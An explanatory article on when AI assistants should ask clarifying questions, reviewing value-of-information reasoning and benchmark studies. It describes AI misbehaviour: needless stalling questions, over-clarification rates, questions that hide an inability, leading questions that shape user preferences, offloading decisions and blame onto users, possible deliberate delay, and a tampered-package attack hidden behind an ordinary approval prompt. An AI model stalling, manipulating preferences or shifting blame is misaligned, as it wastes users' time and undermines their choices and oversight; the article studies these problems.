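# How questions from AI assistants go wrong: shifted responsibility, shaped preferences and stalling

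## What is a question from an AI assistant supposed to achieve?

AI assistants, such as ChatGPT and Claude, are programs that carry out requests people type in ordinary language. Most requests leave something out, and an assistant can ask a clarifying question about it before or during the task. Many assistants now also work as agents, which means they can act through files, browsers and accounts as well as answer in text, so a wrong guess can cost money or destroy work. A well-chosen question prevents that, but a badly chosen one may delay the work for nothing, hand users a decision they are in no position to make, or change the preference the assistant was trying to learn.

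A user asks an AI assistant, "book me a flight to London on Friday". Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) open *Value of Information* with a similar request and point out that a more capable model would be no better able to fill in the budget or departure time, because only the user has that information. Suppose two flights at the same price still have seats, one at eight in the morning and one at six in the evening. The assistant can guess and book the morning flight, ask which one the user wants, or reserve the morning flight and tell the user that it has done so and that they can switch to the evening one until midnight.

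An AI assistant may ask a user for a fact, a preference, a choice of method or permission. "Is the name on your passport the same as on your account?" is a request for a fact, which the user can look up. "Morning or evening?" is a request for a preference, which only the user can supply, although they may not have formed one until asked. "Should I book through the airline or through an agency?" offers a choice between methods. Either would get the user to London, and the assistant may well know more than the user about how they differ, such as in refund terms and who helps when a flight is cancelled. "May I charge £140 to your saved card?" is an approval prompt, a request that the user permit one specific action before the assistant takes it. A single question often combines several of these. A user who answers "yes" to "Shall I book the eight o'clock through the agency?" has expressed a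 preference, chosen a method and authorised a payment, perhaps while thinking only about the time of day.

### When a question is worth its cost

Whether to ask depends on what the assistant would do otherwise. Decision theorists call the relevant quantity the value of information: how much better the expected result becomes if the decision-maker learns the answer before acting. The idea goes back to Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer in 1961 and Ronald Howard in 1966. For an assistant, the rule is to take the expected result when it acts on the answer, subtract the expected result of its best guess, and subtract the cost of asking. If anything is left over, it should ask. For a question $q$ with possible answers $y$:

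$$\text{Net}(q) = \sum_y p(y)\,\max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a)\mid y] \;-\; \max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a)] \;-\; c$$

Here $U(a)$ measures how well action $a$ turns out for the user, $p(y)$ is the probability of answer $y$, and $c$ is the burden of the question, mostly the time and attention it takes from the user.

Suppose a flight at the right time is worth 10, a flight at the wrong time is worth 0, and asking a question subtracts 1. If 70% of the users who send this request want the morning flight, guessing "morning" yields 7 on average. Asking yields 10 − 1 = 9, because the assistant then books the right flight every time, so it should ask. If 95% want the morning flight, guessing yields 9.5 and asking still yields 9, so the assistant should guess, even though one user in twenty will get the wrong flight. The two options are equal at 90%. In general, the assistant should ask when the chance of a wrong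 guess, multiplied by the loss from it, exceeds the value lost by asking. If the wrong flight meant missing a wedding and the loss were 100, the assistant should ask whenever it is less than 99% confident.

The same arithmetic can cover stating an assumption and proceeding if each change to the booking subtracts a set amount from the user's result. The table gives the average result when that amount is 2 (a free cancellation and a short message) and when it is 8 (a mostly non-refundable fare).

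| Users who want the morning flight | Guess silently | Ask first | State assumption, change costs 2 | State assumption, change costs 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 5 | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| 70% | 7 | 9 | 9.4 | 7.6 |
| 95% | 9.5 | 9 | 9.9 | 9.6 |

When mistakes are easy to correct, then, the assistant should not ask even if its guess has only a 70% chance of being right. This assumes that users read the statement. If half of those with the wrong flight overlook it, the expected value of not asking drops from 9.4 to 8.2, and asking is again the better choice.

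Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built this comparison into a method called REVOIR, which estimates the value of asking and the value of acting and picks the higher. They tested it on ambiguous factual questions, with a language model playing the user. In one version the conversation ended with the assistant's answer, and in the other the simulated user could correct a wrong answer. When corrections were possible, REVOIR (running on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model) asked fewer questions, and the total of questions plus corrections also fell. The rival methods all did the opposite. Ordinary reasoning models did not seem to work out when to ask on their own. GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions at the higher reasoning settings, and its answers did not get consistently better.

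A correction also requires more rework the later it comes. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, removed one piece of information from each task they gave to agents and supplied it at a fixed point later. On a benchmark of tool-using tasks, when the missing piece was the goal itself, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded was 0.40 if the agent never learned it. The chance was 0.78 if the agent learned the goal 10% of the way through, 0.50 at 30%, and 0.39 at 70%. Information about which data to use kept its value longer, to about the halfway point. The samples were small. The agents also received the information without asking for it, so these figures measure the value of a perfect answer. In separate sessions, agents could ask questions, and every task lacked some information. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of these sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5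 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none, so whether a model asks seems to depend more on habit than on a calculation of what the answer would be worth.

Dong and colleagues tested whether models can apply the formula in practice. They had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash estimate the probabilities, simulate the possible answers and ask only when the net value was positive. In one task, similar to the example above, the models had to predict which of three new flights a user would pick, based on five earlier choices. Across guessing games, medical diagnosis, flights and online shopping, the rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. Models using the rule also kept asking for longer when the stakes were higher, as they did for a diagnosis worth 10 compared with an animal worth 1. But the rule depends on the accuracy of the models' estimates. With Gemini and a high penalty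 per question, it scored −0.96 on the guessing tasks, where an agent that never asked anything scored 0.

The formula fits requests for permission least well. An assistant could be 99% sure that the user would agree to the £140 charge, and the arithmetic might then favour going ahead without asking. But the user's "yes" authorises the payment as well as informing the assistant, and a prediction that the user would agree doesn't authorise it, even if the prediction is correct.

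### Evidence that asking helps

All of these experiments used simulated users or recorded choices. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023; revised version published 2025) tested clarifying questions on people. Its method, generative active task elicitation (GATE), is a form of preference elicitation, which means finding out what a person wants by asking or by offering choices. A language model questions a person for up to five minutes. A language model then uses the transcript to predict the person's judgements on new cases, which the person judges independently. In the main experiments, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 did both jobs.

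Each of the 388 participants worked on one of three tasks. The model had to predict which of 16 newspaper and magazine articles they would want to read, in which of 28 situations they would find it acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which of 54 strings they would accept as a well-formed email address. Some participants answered open-ended questions, some answered yes-or-no questions, and some judged examples that the model generated. Others wrote a paragraph about their preferences instead of answering questions. In the article task only, two more groups labelled existing articles. The score was the probability that the model assigned to the person's actual judgement, tracked minute by minute so that faster learning raised the score.

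Open-ended questions did significantly better than the written paragraphs on articles and email addresses, and better than labelled examples on articles. On the moral task they only matched the paragraphs. Across all types of question, GATE beat written paragraphs in 7 of 10 settings on the time-weighted score and in 6 of 10 on the absolute score in the 2023 preprint. In the 2025 version, GATE generally still led at the end of the five minutes, though not always by a statistically significant margin. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that questions lead to good predictions sooner and then stop adding much. That early advantage matters if the main concern is saving the user's time.

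Part of the reason a few questions beat a paragraph that the user could fill with anything seems to be that people overrate how much they have written down. On a seven-point scale, participants rated how well their descriptions covered their preferences at 5.3 for articles and 5.4 for the moral task. After they saw the test cases, the ratings fell to 3.9 and 4.8. One participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". On the email task, predictions were slightly worse with the paragraphs than with no information, although this could be noise.

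The 2023 version of GPT-4 is now several generations old, and Li and colleagues got mixed results when they tested other models. With GPT-4o as the predictor, the article result held but the email result weakened, apparently because GPT-4o interpreted stray answers too literally. Mixtral, an open model, scored about as well as GPT-4 at asking questions, but it tended to stay on the first topic that came up. It asked one participant who mentioned post-apocalyptic fiction more than ten questions about it. When the participant asked to talk about running instead, Mixtral asked whether running builds resilience in emergencies.

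Newer results support this, though they also come from simulated users. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on household cooking tasks in which the user had hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. With Llama-3.1-70B, a 2024 model, and some example users to learn from, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of the preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also scored about six points higher than an assistant that always asked, which suggests that choosing the question well matters more than asking often.

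*SWE-Clar*, by Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), tests the strongest current models on 100 programming tasks based on real freelance jobs worth at least $4,000 each. An agent questions a simulated client, then has to build the software with no further help. GPT-6 Astra did best, passing 67% of the tasks. Across nine models, those that understood the client's requirements better after the questioning also delivered more working software (a correlation of 0.89). This could be because good questions help, or because stronger models are simply better at both.

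People also seem to like the questions. In an experiment with 180 participants, *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that clarifying questions raised satisfaction and the feeling that the assistant had understood.

### Three assumptions behind the rule

The flight example depends on three assumptions, any of which can be false: that the answer could change what the assistant does, that the user is the right person to decide, and that the question itself doesn't influence the user's answer.

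If the evening flight has sold out, the assistant will book the morning one whatever the user says, so asking yields 9 and booking without asking yields 10. (The question is still worth asking if the user would rather not go at all than go in the morning.) A stalling question delays the work although no likely answer would change what the assistant does next. Such a question can still look useful because it may reduce uncertainty. For example, the answer to "Is this trip for work or for pleasure?" would give the assistant information about the user but wouldn't help it choose which seat to book. To measure the difference, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built a version of REVOIR that chose questions by how much uncertainty they removed. On the small Llama model, this version asked up to nine questions per conversation and stayed below 0.54 on a correctness scale from 0 to 1, while REVOIR reached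 0.55 with fewer than six.

Suppose the assistant asks whether to book through the airline or the agency. One is clearly better for this user, and the assistant's best guess is right 70% of the time, but the user has no idea and picks at random. An assistant that follows the answer gets an average of 5 − 1 = 4, when it could have averaged 7 by deciding for itself. The formula accounts for this only if someone enters a realistic estimate of how much the user knows, and it has no term for blame. If the agency goes bankrupt, the user will be on record as having chosen it. Responsibility offloading means using a question to shift a decision, or the blame for its result, to a user who is not well placed to take it on.

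The last assumption is the hardest to check from the outside. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues state this assumption in their proof that free information never lowers the expected result. They consider only "questions that change only information" and leave the worth of each action unchanged. But suppose the assistant writes, "Most travellers prefer the morning flight. Shall I book that one?" A user with no settled view says yes, and the assistant books it. The booking matches the answer, so the formula gives a 9, just as it would for a user who had wanted the morning flight before being asked. This is preference shaping, which means changing what people want, or say they want, by how they are asked.

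Li and colleagues looked for such an effect in the GATE experiments. They compared participants who had talked to the model with those who had only written a paragraph, and saw no shift in the share who said yes to each test case. However, a comparison between groups cannot detect changes that cancel out across people, and nobody had designed the questions to favour one answer.

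## When does asking only delay the work?

You can test whether a question is stalling by listing the user's likely answers and what the assistant would do after each one. If the next step is always the same, the assistant should take it without asking.

*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes an office task in which a user asks an agent to work out each employee's total earnings from the April attendance file and a document of salary rates, and to save the totals in a spreadsheet. If the agent would build the same spreadsheet for the accountant as for the user's own records, asking which it is for only delays the work. Asking whether the user pays extra for overtime is useful if the documents don't mention it, because the totals depend on the answer.

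The test must count only likely answers. A user could reply to any question with "forget it, cancel the whole thing", and if that counted, every question would pass. The test also depends on when the agent needs the answer. The answer to "Should the names be in alphabetical order?" affects the finished spreadsheet, but the agent can calculate every total before it needs to know, so it has no reason to stop and wait for a reply.

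### What stalling questions look like

The clearest example of a question that only delays the work is one the user has already answered, such as "Which month is this for?" when the user has already named the month. "Which folder is the attendance file in?" is less clear-cut. The answer tells the agent where to look, but the agent could find the same file by searching the folders, so a test for needless questions should consider what the agent can find out alone. An agent may also ask about overtime twice because the user's first reply came so many steps ago that it is no longer in the model's context. Repeating a question is reasonable if the first reply was vague.

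"I've done the first twenty employees. Shall I continue?" is a stalling question if the user asked for all sixty, because the only likely answer is yes. It would be a good question if the agent had just found that half the attendance records were missing, since some users would then want it to stop.

An agent may also ask a question instead of admitting that it can't do something. Suppose it can't open the document of salary rates and asks whether the user would prefer weekly or monthly totals. It can't calculate either total without those rates. It should tell the user that the document won't open and ask for another copy so it can continue.

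A pause before an irreversible step isn't stalling, though it can look like it by this test. If the agent is about to email payslips to sixty people, the user will almost certainly say yes, but the rare "no" matters far more than its probability suggests because nobody can unsend the emails. The agent also needs the "yes" as permission. Benchmark designers make some allowance for this. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, don't count confirmations that a company's rules require, and Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *One More Turn, Less Regret*, note that extra confirmation may be preferable when the stakes are high.

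### Measuring needless questions

Zhang and colleagues gave eight models customer-service tasks in retail, airlines, telecoms and online shopping. A language model played the customer, with instructions to give details only when asked. Each optional question took one unit of the customer's attention, plus up to one more if it was hard to read and up to one more if it wasn't worth asking. A separate model judged whether it was worth asking, without seeing the reply. To score well, a question had to ask for something that the task needed and the customer could supply, and that wasn't already in the conversation or available through the agent's tools. Asking a customer with only one order to confirm which order they meant would score badly.

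This cost seems to reflect how tiring a conversation is, even when the number of questions is the same. Two annotators compared pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions, and in 75% of the judgements that weren't ties, they found the higher-cost one more tiring. The judge's score for whether the questions were worth asking predicted their choices nearly as well on its own (74%), while the number of words in the questions did little better than chance (57%). However, the annotators were reading transcripts, and people who have to answer the questions might feel differently.

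With no limit, the agents asked 2.84 questions per session. Limits of one, two and three questions reduced the demand on users' attention by 73%, 52% and 36%, though much of that reduction follows directly from the limit. The agents kept 86–94% of their task reward, but this range understates the loss because agents that asked nothing already earned most of the reward. Of the reward that asking added, the agents kept 49% with a limit of one question, 71% with two and 80% with three.

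The questions that the limit of three prevented therefore had some value. They added 1.8 points of reward (on a 100-point scale) per unit of attention, about half the average for all questions. A user should prefer the limit only if they would give up more than 1.8 points to save a unit of attention. The benefit of asking also varied widely between models. On the telecoms tasks with no limit, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per session and gained 5.5 points from them, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9.

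Ta and colleagues measure the waste by comparing each model with a reference strategy. Their benchmark, RegretBench, contains ambiguous requests, each with a hidden list of possible meanings. For example, a question about a contestant on a show might fit a man or a woman. The model can ask a simulated user up to five questions before it answers. It earns 1 point for finding the right meaning and loses points for everything it writes and for questions that don't help, including any it asks once the meaning is clear. The reference strategy comes from a planning program that works directly with the list of meanings, and a model's regret is how far its score falls below the planner's.

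GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout both found the right meaning in 79–80% of conversations. But GPT-4.1 took 1.2 turns on average and scored 0.66, while Llama took 2.1 turns and scored 0.44, with penalties more than six times as high as GPT-4.1's. K2Think V2, a reasoning model, had the most extreme result. It was right 74% of the time but took 4.1 turns and scored −4.24. Most of that loss came from the deduction for length (4.58), and only 0.48 came from penalties, so the low score reflects wordiness more than useless questions. A useful question can also lose points if it doesn't match any distinction in the benchmark's list.

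Pu and colleagues come closest to running the same-next-step test. They removed one or two pieces of information from each task, had agents attempt the task several times without them, and sorted the 285 resulting tasks by outcome. They called a gap "outcome-critical" if the agents always failed and "benign" if they reliably filled it in themselves. They then let agents question a simulated user. On the tool-using tasks with benign gaps, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded averaged 94% across five models, whether or not agents could ask questions. With outcome-critical gaps, being able to ask raised that average from about 10% to just over 60%.

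A language model also labelled the runs in which agents asked questions. It counted a run as over-clarified if the agent repeated a question, asked about something the task already stated, or asked many questions for little improvement. It counted a run as under-clarified if the agent asked too little or acted on an assumption it should have checked. A run could get both labels, for instance if the agent asked about the file format but not which file to use.

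| Model | Over-clarified | Under-clarified |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 38% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15% | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12% | 27% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8% | 31% |

The models that asked more needless questions missed fewer necessary ones, which suggests that they differ partly in how readily they ask questions in general. These rates may be higher than in ordinary use, because Pu and colleagues told the agents that critical information might be missing from the task and that they should ask for it.

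### Guessing when a question was needed

Early chatbots mostly made the opposite mistake of answering when they should have asked. Herlihy, Neville and colleagues sorted 600 messages from a public collection of chats by how much they left out (*On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, 2024). More than 23% were missing information that made them hard to answer well. GPT-4, then the leading model, usually answered such messages directly. It also hedged, giving a long answer that covered many possibilities. Asked "Is my outfit appropriate for the event?", a hedging chatbot goes through dress codes, fabrics and colours, and the user has to find the part that applies to them. Asking "What are you wearing, and what is the dress code?" would be quicker for both sides.

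*When and What to Ask* (Zhao, Fang and Cheng, 2026) introduced AskBench, which tests for the same mistake. Half of the benchmark consists of 400 questions from mathematics, medicine, science and general reasoning, with important details removed or made vague. Each model had three turns, the last of which had to be an answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 obtained every missing detail before answering in only about 12% of cases, and in those cases they never went on to ask a needless follow-up.

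The 12% figure probably overstates the problem. Gemini answered 57% of the questions correctly, so in at least 44% of cases it was right without obtaining every detail on the list. Some of those details can't have been necessary, and asking for them might have been stalling. Some questions may also have been multiple-choice, where a guess can succeed. But Gemini's accuracy on the complete versions was between 86% and 95%, so the missing details still lowered its accuracy a lot.

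Both of those models date from 2025, but newer ones also ask too little on some tasks. In Zhang and colleagues' shopping tasks, the customer withheld an average of 7.1 requirements, such as size, dietary needs or a price limit. Agents obtained only 31% of these requirements, even with no limit on questions. Zhang and colleagues conclude that missed requirements were a bigger problem than excess questions on these tasks. A benchmark that scores only the questions an agent asks can't detect missed requirements, because an agent that asks one excellent question and misses six others would still score highly.

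Asking too little can also do more harm than asking too much. On Pu and colleagues' programming tasks, GPT-5.2 asked more needless questions than any other model. It used the question tool in 81% of runs, and its success rate rose from 69% to 91%. Gemini 3 Flash never used the tool, and its success rate went from 73% to 72%. In RegretBench, K2-V2 asked almost no questions and found the right meaning in only 39% of conversations, the lowest rate of any model. These comparisons favour asking, though, because simulated users reply at once and don't get annoyed.

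### How many questions to ask

Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, built a mathematical model of the trade-off between the number of questions and how well the result fits the user. Suppose an assistant is planning a trip that involves $n$ yes-or-no choices. There are two types of traveller, one that leans towards expensive options and one that leans towards cheap ones, and each traveller departs from their type on any given choice with probability $p$. The assistant knows how common each type is but not which type this user is. It asks about $k$ of the choices and guesses the rest. If it gets $B$ of its guesses wrong, the user's result is

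$$U = n - k - B$$

so a question costs as much as a wrong guess. This means that a question can't pay for itself by settling only the choice it asks about. It has to improve the guesses about the others.

Suppose there are ten choices, the two types are equally common, and $p$ is 10%. With no questions, the assistant gets half the choices right and the result averages 5. One question reveals the user's type with 90% reliability and raises the average to about 7.4. A second question lowers it to about 6.6, because it subtracts another point and doesn't improve the guesses (if the two answers disagree, the assistant can only guess at random). If $p$ is 40%, even the first question lowers the average, because one answer reveals so little about the other choices.

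Now suppose that nine in ten travellers prefer expensive options and that $p$ is 5%. If the assistant asks nothing and plans an expensive trip for everyone, the average result is 8.6, with 9.5 for the majority and 0.5 for travellers on a tight budget. If it asks one question and follows the answer throughout, both groups get about 8.1. The question lowers the average by about half a point but raises the result for travellers on a tight budget by more than seven points. With thirty choices instead of ten, the question raises the average too, from 25.8 to 26.2.

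Two questions can be worth asking together even if the same-next-step test makes each look almost useless on its own. If the model keeps the nine-to-one split but $p$ rises to 20%, a traveller who picks the cheap option once is still probably the expensive type (69%), so one answer wouldn't change the rest of the plan. After two cheap picks, the cheap type is more likely (64%) and the plan changes. The assistant should therefore sometimes apply the test to a group of questions.

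Park and colleagues checked the model's predictions against 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. The task was to predict which two kinds each person liked best, and each question counted as 0.3 of a wrong guess. Asking about four kinds gave the best average result. When they gave more weight to the people with the worst results, the best number rose to nine and then to all ten. But more concern for fairness doesn't always mean more questions. In the theoretical version, a question counts as much as a wrong guess, so asking about everything leaves every user with a score of zero, and the best number eventually falls again. The model also assumes that every user finds questions equally tiresome and that the assistant knows how common each taste is.

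### What training rewards

Herlihy and colleagues conjecture that chatbots guess and hedge because of how developers train them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's replies, and training makes the highly rated kinds more common. At the time, raters mostly judged each reply on its own. In the flight example, asking beat guessing by 9 to 7, but only once the user had answered and the assistant had booked. A rater who sees just the first reply compares a booking that is probably right with a question that hasn't yet led to a booking. Raters also can't know what the user wanted, so a confident wrong guess may look fine to them. Herlihy and colleagues showed that GPT-4 behaved as their conjecture predicts, but they didn't retrain a model with ratings of whole conversations to see whether the habit disappeared.

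Zhao and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, by rewarding it for asking about missing details, and their results show how this can lead to needless questions. The model lost 2 points for answering too early but only 0.8 for a question that targeted nothing on the list of missing details, so when in doubt it risked less by asking. After training, it obtained every missing detail in 68% of cases, up from 21%, and its accuracy rose from 33% to 62%. It also asked a needless follow-up in 3% of cases, up from 0.3%.

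A second version, trained to correct false claims in the user's message, asked needless follow-ups in 46% of conversations that contained such claims. On a separate set of requests that were already clear, the untrained model always answered directly, while the two trained versions did so 62.5% and 50% of the time. Those percentages suggest the set had only about eight requests, so the exact rates mean little. But a drop makes sense, because the training tasks all seem to have had something missing or false in them, which would teach a model to always ask before it answers.

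Instructions can have a similar effect. Pu and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the same 300 attempts with different descriptions of the user. When the instructions described a supervisor waiting to answer questions and told the model not to guess, it asked 266 questions. When they described a busy executive, it asked 124 and made less progress on the tasks. But telling a model to ask less doesn't always work so well. Across Zhang and colleagues' eight models, an instruction to ask sparingly and concisely reduced the demands on users' attention by only 16%.

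### Is the delay deliberate?

A needless question doesn't show that an assistant intended to stall. The same-next-step test describes only the effect of a question, not why the assistant asked it. These studies scored what the models asked and what the questions achieved, but none tested for an intention to delay.

The limited evidence on causes points to more ordinary ones, such as training, instructions and poor memory. Zhang and colleagues had agents review each question before sending it. When the agents could check a record of the user's earlier answers, they removed 20% of the questions that the judge had rated lowest and 5% of those it had rated highest. Without the record, they removed good and bad questions alike. This suggests that agents ask at least some needless questions because they lose track of the conversation.

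To test whether a model is stalling intentionally, researchers could give it the same task under two conditions, one in which delay serves one of its goals and one in which it doesn't. They would also need to check that the model could have answered its own questions, perhaps by asking it those questions in a separate session. If it asked more needless questions when delay served its goal, forgetfulness would no longer be a good explanation.

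## When does a question give the user a decision the assistant should make?

Even when the answer to a question would change what an assistant does, the user may be the wrong person to ask. Suppose a bakery owner asks an agent to speed up her ordering website. The agent finds that the site reads every past order each time it loads a page and asks, "Should I add a B-tree index or a hash index?" The two answers lead to different next steps, so the question isn't stalling. But the owner has never heard of either kind of index. She can pick one at random or ask the agent which it recommends, and neither reply gives the agent any information it lacked.

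### What makes a decision the user's

Whether the user or the assistant should decide depends on who knows how the options would turn out, whose values the choice depends on, who has to live with the result, and who has the right to choose.

A variant of the value-of-information rule covers knowledge. Suppose the user's answer would be right with probability $r$, the assistant's own choice would be right with probability $p$, a mistake costs $L$, and the question costs $c$. Handing over the decision improves the expected result only if

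$$(r - p)\,L > c$$

In the earlier choice between the airline and the agency, $r$ was 50% and $p$ was 70%, so the left side is negative and the question isn't worth asking even if it takes no time or attention. Suppose explaining the options first would raise $r$ to 80%, but the explanation and question together would take 3 units of the user's time and attention. If a mistake would lose the user 10 units, the gain is only 1, so the assistant should decide by itself. If it would lose them 100, the gain is 10, so the assistant should explain and then ask.

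This formula assumes that the right answer is the same whoever gives it, which is roughly true of database indexes but much less true of whether to forgive someone. An assistant that had read years of a person's messages might predict their choice correctly, but the person would still have to do the forgiving. People seem to separate doing the work from making the decision. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a study of how people want to divide activities with AI agents, participants judged how much of the work an AI should carry out separately from who should keep authority over consequential decisions. They also valued taking part in some activities for the experience itself.

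People who have to live with the result of a decision have a strong claim to be heard, but that doesn't always make the decision theirs. Airline passengers would suffer most from a bad landing, and they can decide whether to take the flight, but a pilot who asked them to choose the runway would be failing them.

Authority can come from ownership, a job or an earlier agreement. The bakery owner's request for a faster website gives the agent permission to make ordinary technical changes, but not to rent a more expensive server. Sometimes the user lacks authority too. An employee may know a company's customer records better than anyone and still have no right to send them to an outside firm, so an agent that asks the employee for permission has asked the wrong person.

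*Agent-Native Applications* (2026), a paper on software design, gives similar reasons for an agent to involve a person: it needs their authority, their judgement of the context, or clarification of what they meant. Routine work within agreed limits should go ahead without review.

These considerations often point to different people, and then it helps to divide the decision. A patient choosing between two drugs may not know how likely each is to work or what side effects it has, and a doctor can tell them. But the doctor can't look up how many months of nausea an extra year of life is worth to this patient. If the doctor asks "Which drug do you want?" without giving any more information, the patient has to do the doctor's part as well.

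### A choice the user cannot judge

A database index, like the index of a book, lets the database find entries without reading everything. A B-tree index keeps its entries sorted, so it can find one order number or all the orders from last week. A hash index finds only exact matches, so it won't help if the slow page on the bakery's website lists recent orders by date.

The agent can find all this out by reading the site's code, and it can time the page before and after the change. The owner wants a fast website and has no preference about indexes themselves. If the agent chooses badly, it can usually remove the index and build another. So it should choose the index itself and briefly tell her what it did, in case she later hires someone who needs to know.

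Some decisions about the same job do belong to the owner. If building the index would stop the site from taking orders for ten minutes, the agent could ask, "Can the site be closed for ten minutes at nine tonight?" She knows when her customers order, and she would lose the sales. Technical choices often involve a question like this about money, time or risk, and the agent has to find it and ask it in terms the user can judge.

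The division would be different with another user. A database engineer might know that next month's redesign will change how the site searches its orders, in which case the agent's original question would be a good one.

Expertise also varies within one person. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It describes an accountant who has never used Python but can tell the agent exactly which reconciliation rules a Python script must enforce. Anthropic counts this person as an expert at the task. An agent should ask such a user how to treat a payment that arrives after the month has closed, but choose the software library itself.

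Claude Code's users already divide decisions roughly in this way. A language model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and judged who had made them. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what would count as finished, and about 20% of the execution decisions, such as what code to write and which commands to run. These figures don't show who should have made the decisions. The agent may have pushed some of that 20% onto users who would rather not have decided.

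### A choice the assistant should not settle

Suppose a man who hasn't spoken to his sister for six years asks an assistant to write her a message. The assistant probably writes better than he does, and it may know more about how people tend to react to apologies. But he knows what they quarrelled about and what she is likely to resent. Only he can say whether he is sorry, and the message will go out under his name. If the assistant adds an apology he doesn't mean, the message will mislead his sister.

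The result affects her too, and nobody has asked her anything. If the draft offers regular visits that he never intended to make, she may be hurt a second time. That is a reason for the assistant to be careful about promises, even if the man approves the wording.

A good question here would be, "Do you want to apologise for something, or just let her know that you'd like to talk?" It would be worse to ask, "Should the tone be warm or formal?" He can answer that easily, but the assistant will then decide for itself whether the message contains an apology, which matters more than the tone.

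He can still refuse to send the draft. But *When History Overrides Intent* (2026), a paper on whether users can change direction partway through a conversation with a language model, argues that having the final say over whether to use AI-written text doesn't by itself give a person control over what that text does. A man who has put off this message for six years may accept the first draft that sounds reasonable, even if it takes a position on the quarrel that he would never have chosen himself.

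The assistant can still choose the length and order of the sentences in the user's message to his sister, and it can warn him that demanding a quick reply may pressure her. It can also say which version it thinks is more likely to get an answer, as long as he chooses which one to send.

*HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a benchmark of how well assistants support people's control over their own lives, tests whether a model will make an important life decision for a user. A simulated user asks the model to decide, for example, whether they should quit their job, and says they will act on the answer. Models consistently left the decision to the user in early trials, so the designers made the test harder by adding reasons for the model to decide, such as the user's stress. The test is based on the view that people shouldn't rely on current models for consequential decisions in a single brief exchange.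 This view doesn't rule out giving advice, and it might not apply to a long conversation in which the assistant has learned a lot about the person.

### What agents ask about

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares how often Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification with how often users interrupted it, using data from real use in late 2025 and early 2026. Users with around ten sessions of experience interrupted in 5% of turns, where a turn is the agent's work between a user's message and its next stop. More experienced users interrupted in about 9%. On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

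The table lists the common reasons for stopping in a sample of 500,000 completed turns and what each kind of stop requires from the user.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | What it needed from the user |
| --- | --- | --- |
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | A preference, a choice of method, or both |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Facts |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | Facts or preferences |
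| To request missing passwords or access | 12% | Access |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | Permission |

Offering a choice between approaches is the most common reason for asking, at 35%, and the category where offloading is most likely. But it includes very different questions, since "Should customers be able to cancel an order after paying?" and "Should I store cancelled orders in a separate table?" could both count. The bakery owner should answer the first but would struggle with the second. Many Claude Code users are software engineers who could answer both, so the 35% is not a rate of offloading.

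The finding that Claude Code asks more on harder tasks has a similar problem. Anthropic says it suggests that the model has some sense of its own uncertainty, but concedes that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. An agent that is unsure about a technical matter has reason to investigate further, but it has reason to ask the user only if the user is likely to know more. Claude also sorted the data, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from checking the underlying sessions by hand.

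The most common reason users interrupted the agent was to supply missing technical context or correct it (32%), so in many sessions the user knew something useful that the agent hadn't asked for.

A model may recognise when it should ask and still not ask. *DelegationBench* (2026) tested models on 156 scenarios about when an agent should act and when it should ask. Every model stopped to ask less often when acting than when judging proposed actions. The scenarios were invented and three computer-science students supplied the labels, so the correct answers are open to dispute, but the gap between a model's judgements and its behaviour doesn't depend on the labels.

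### How people answer approval prompts

A user who is asked to approve a command has the right to decide what happens on their own computer, but may not know what the command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that asks permission to build a program. The program depends on a package that an attacker has tampered with, and building it runs hidden code that reads the user's login key for other machines. The prompt shows an ordinary build command, so even a user who studied it carefully could approve it.

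Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files. They conclude that neither users nor agents can reliably tell what a command will do to a computer's files. Since the collection contains only reports of problems, it can't show how often approvals go wrong.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests to take a single action but reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents. Users might reject more plans because they can judge them. A plan describes what the agent intends to do, so a user who wanted something else will notice. Alternatively, a plan might just contain more to disagree with, and rejecting one may be a normal way of revising it. Most single commands are also routine, so part of the high approval rate is what one would expect from careful users.

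The same post describes an experiment that avoids this last problem, because the right answer was clearly no. An outside company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. During each session, one permission prompt showed an obviously dangerous command, although nothing dangerous would have run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in the session, and about 5% when it came after 50 or more other prompts.

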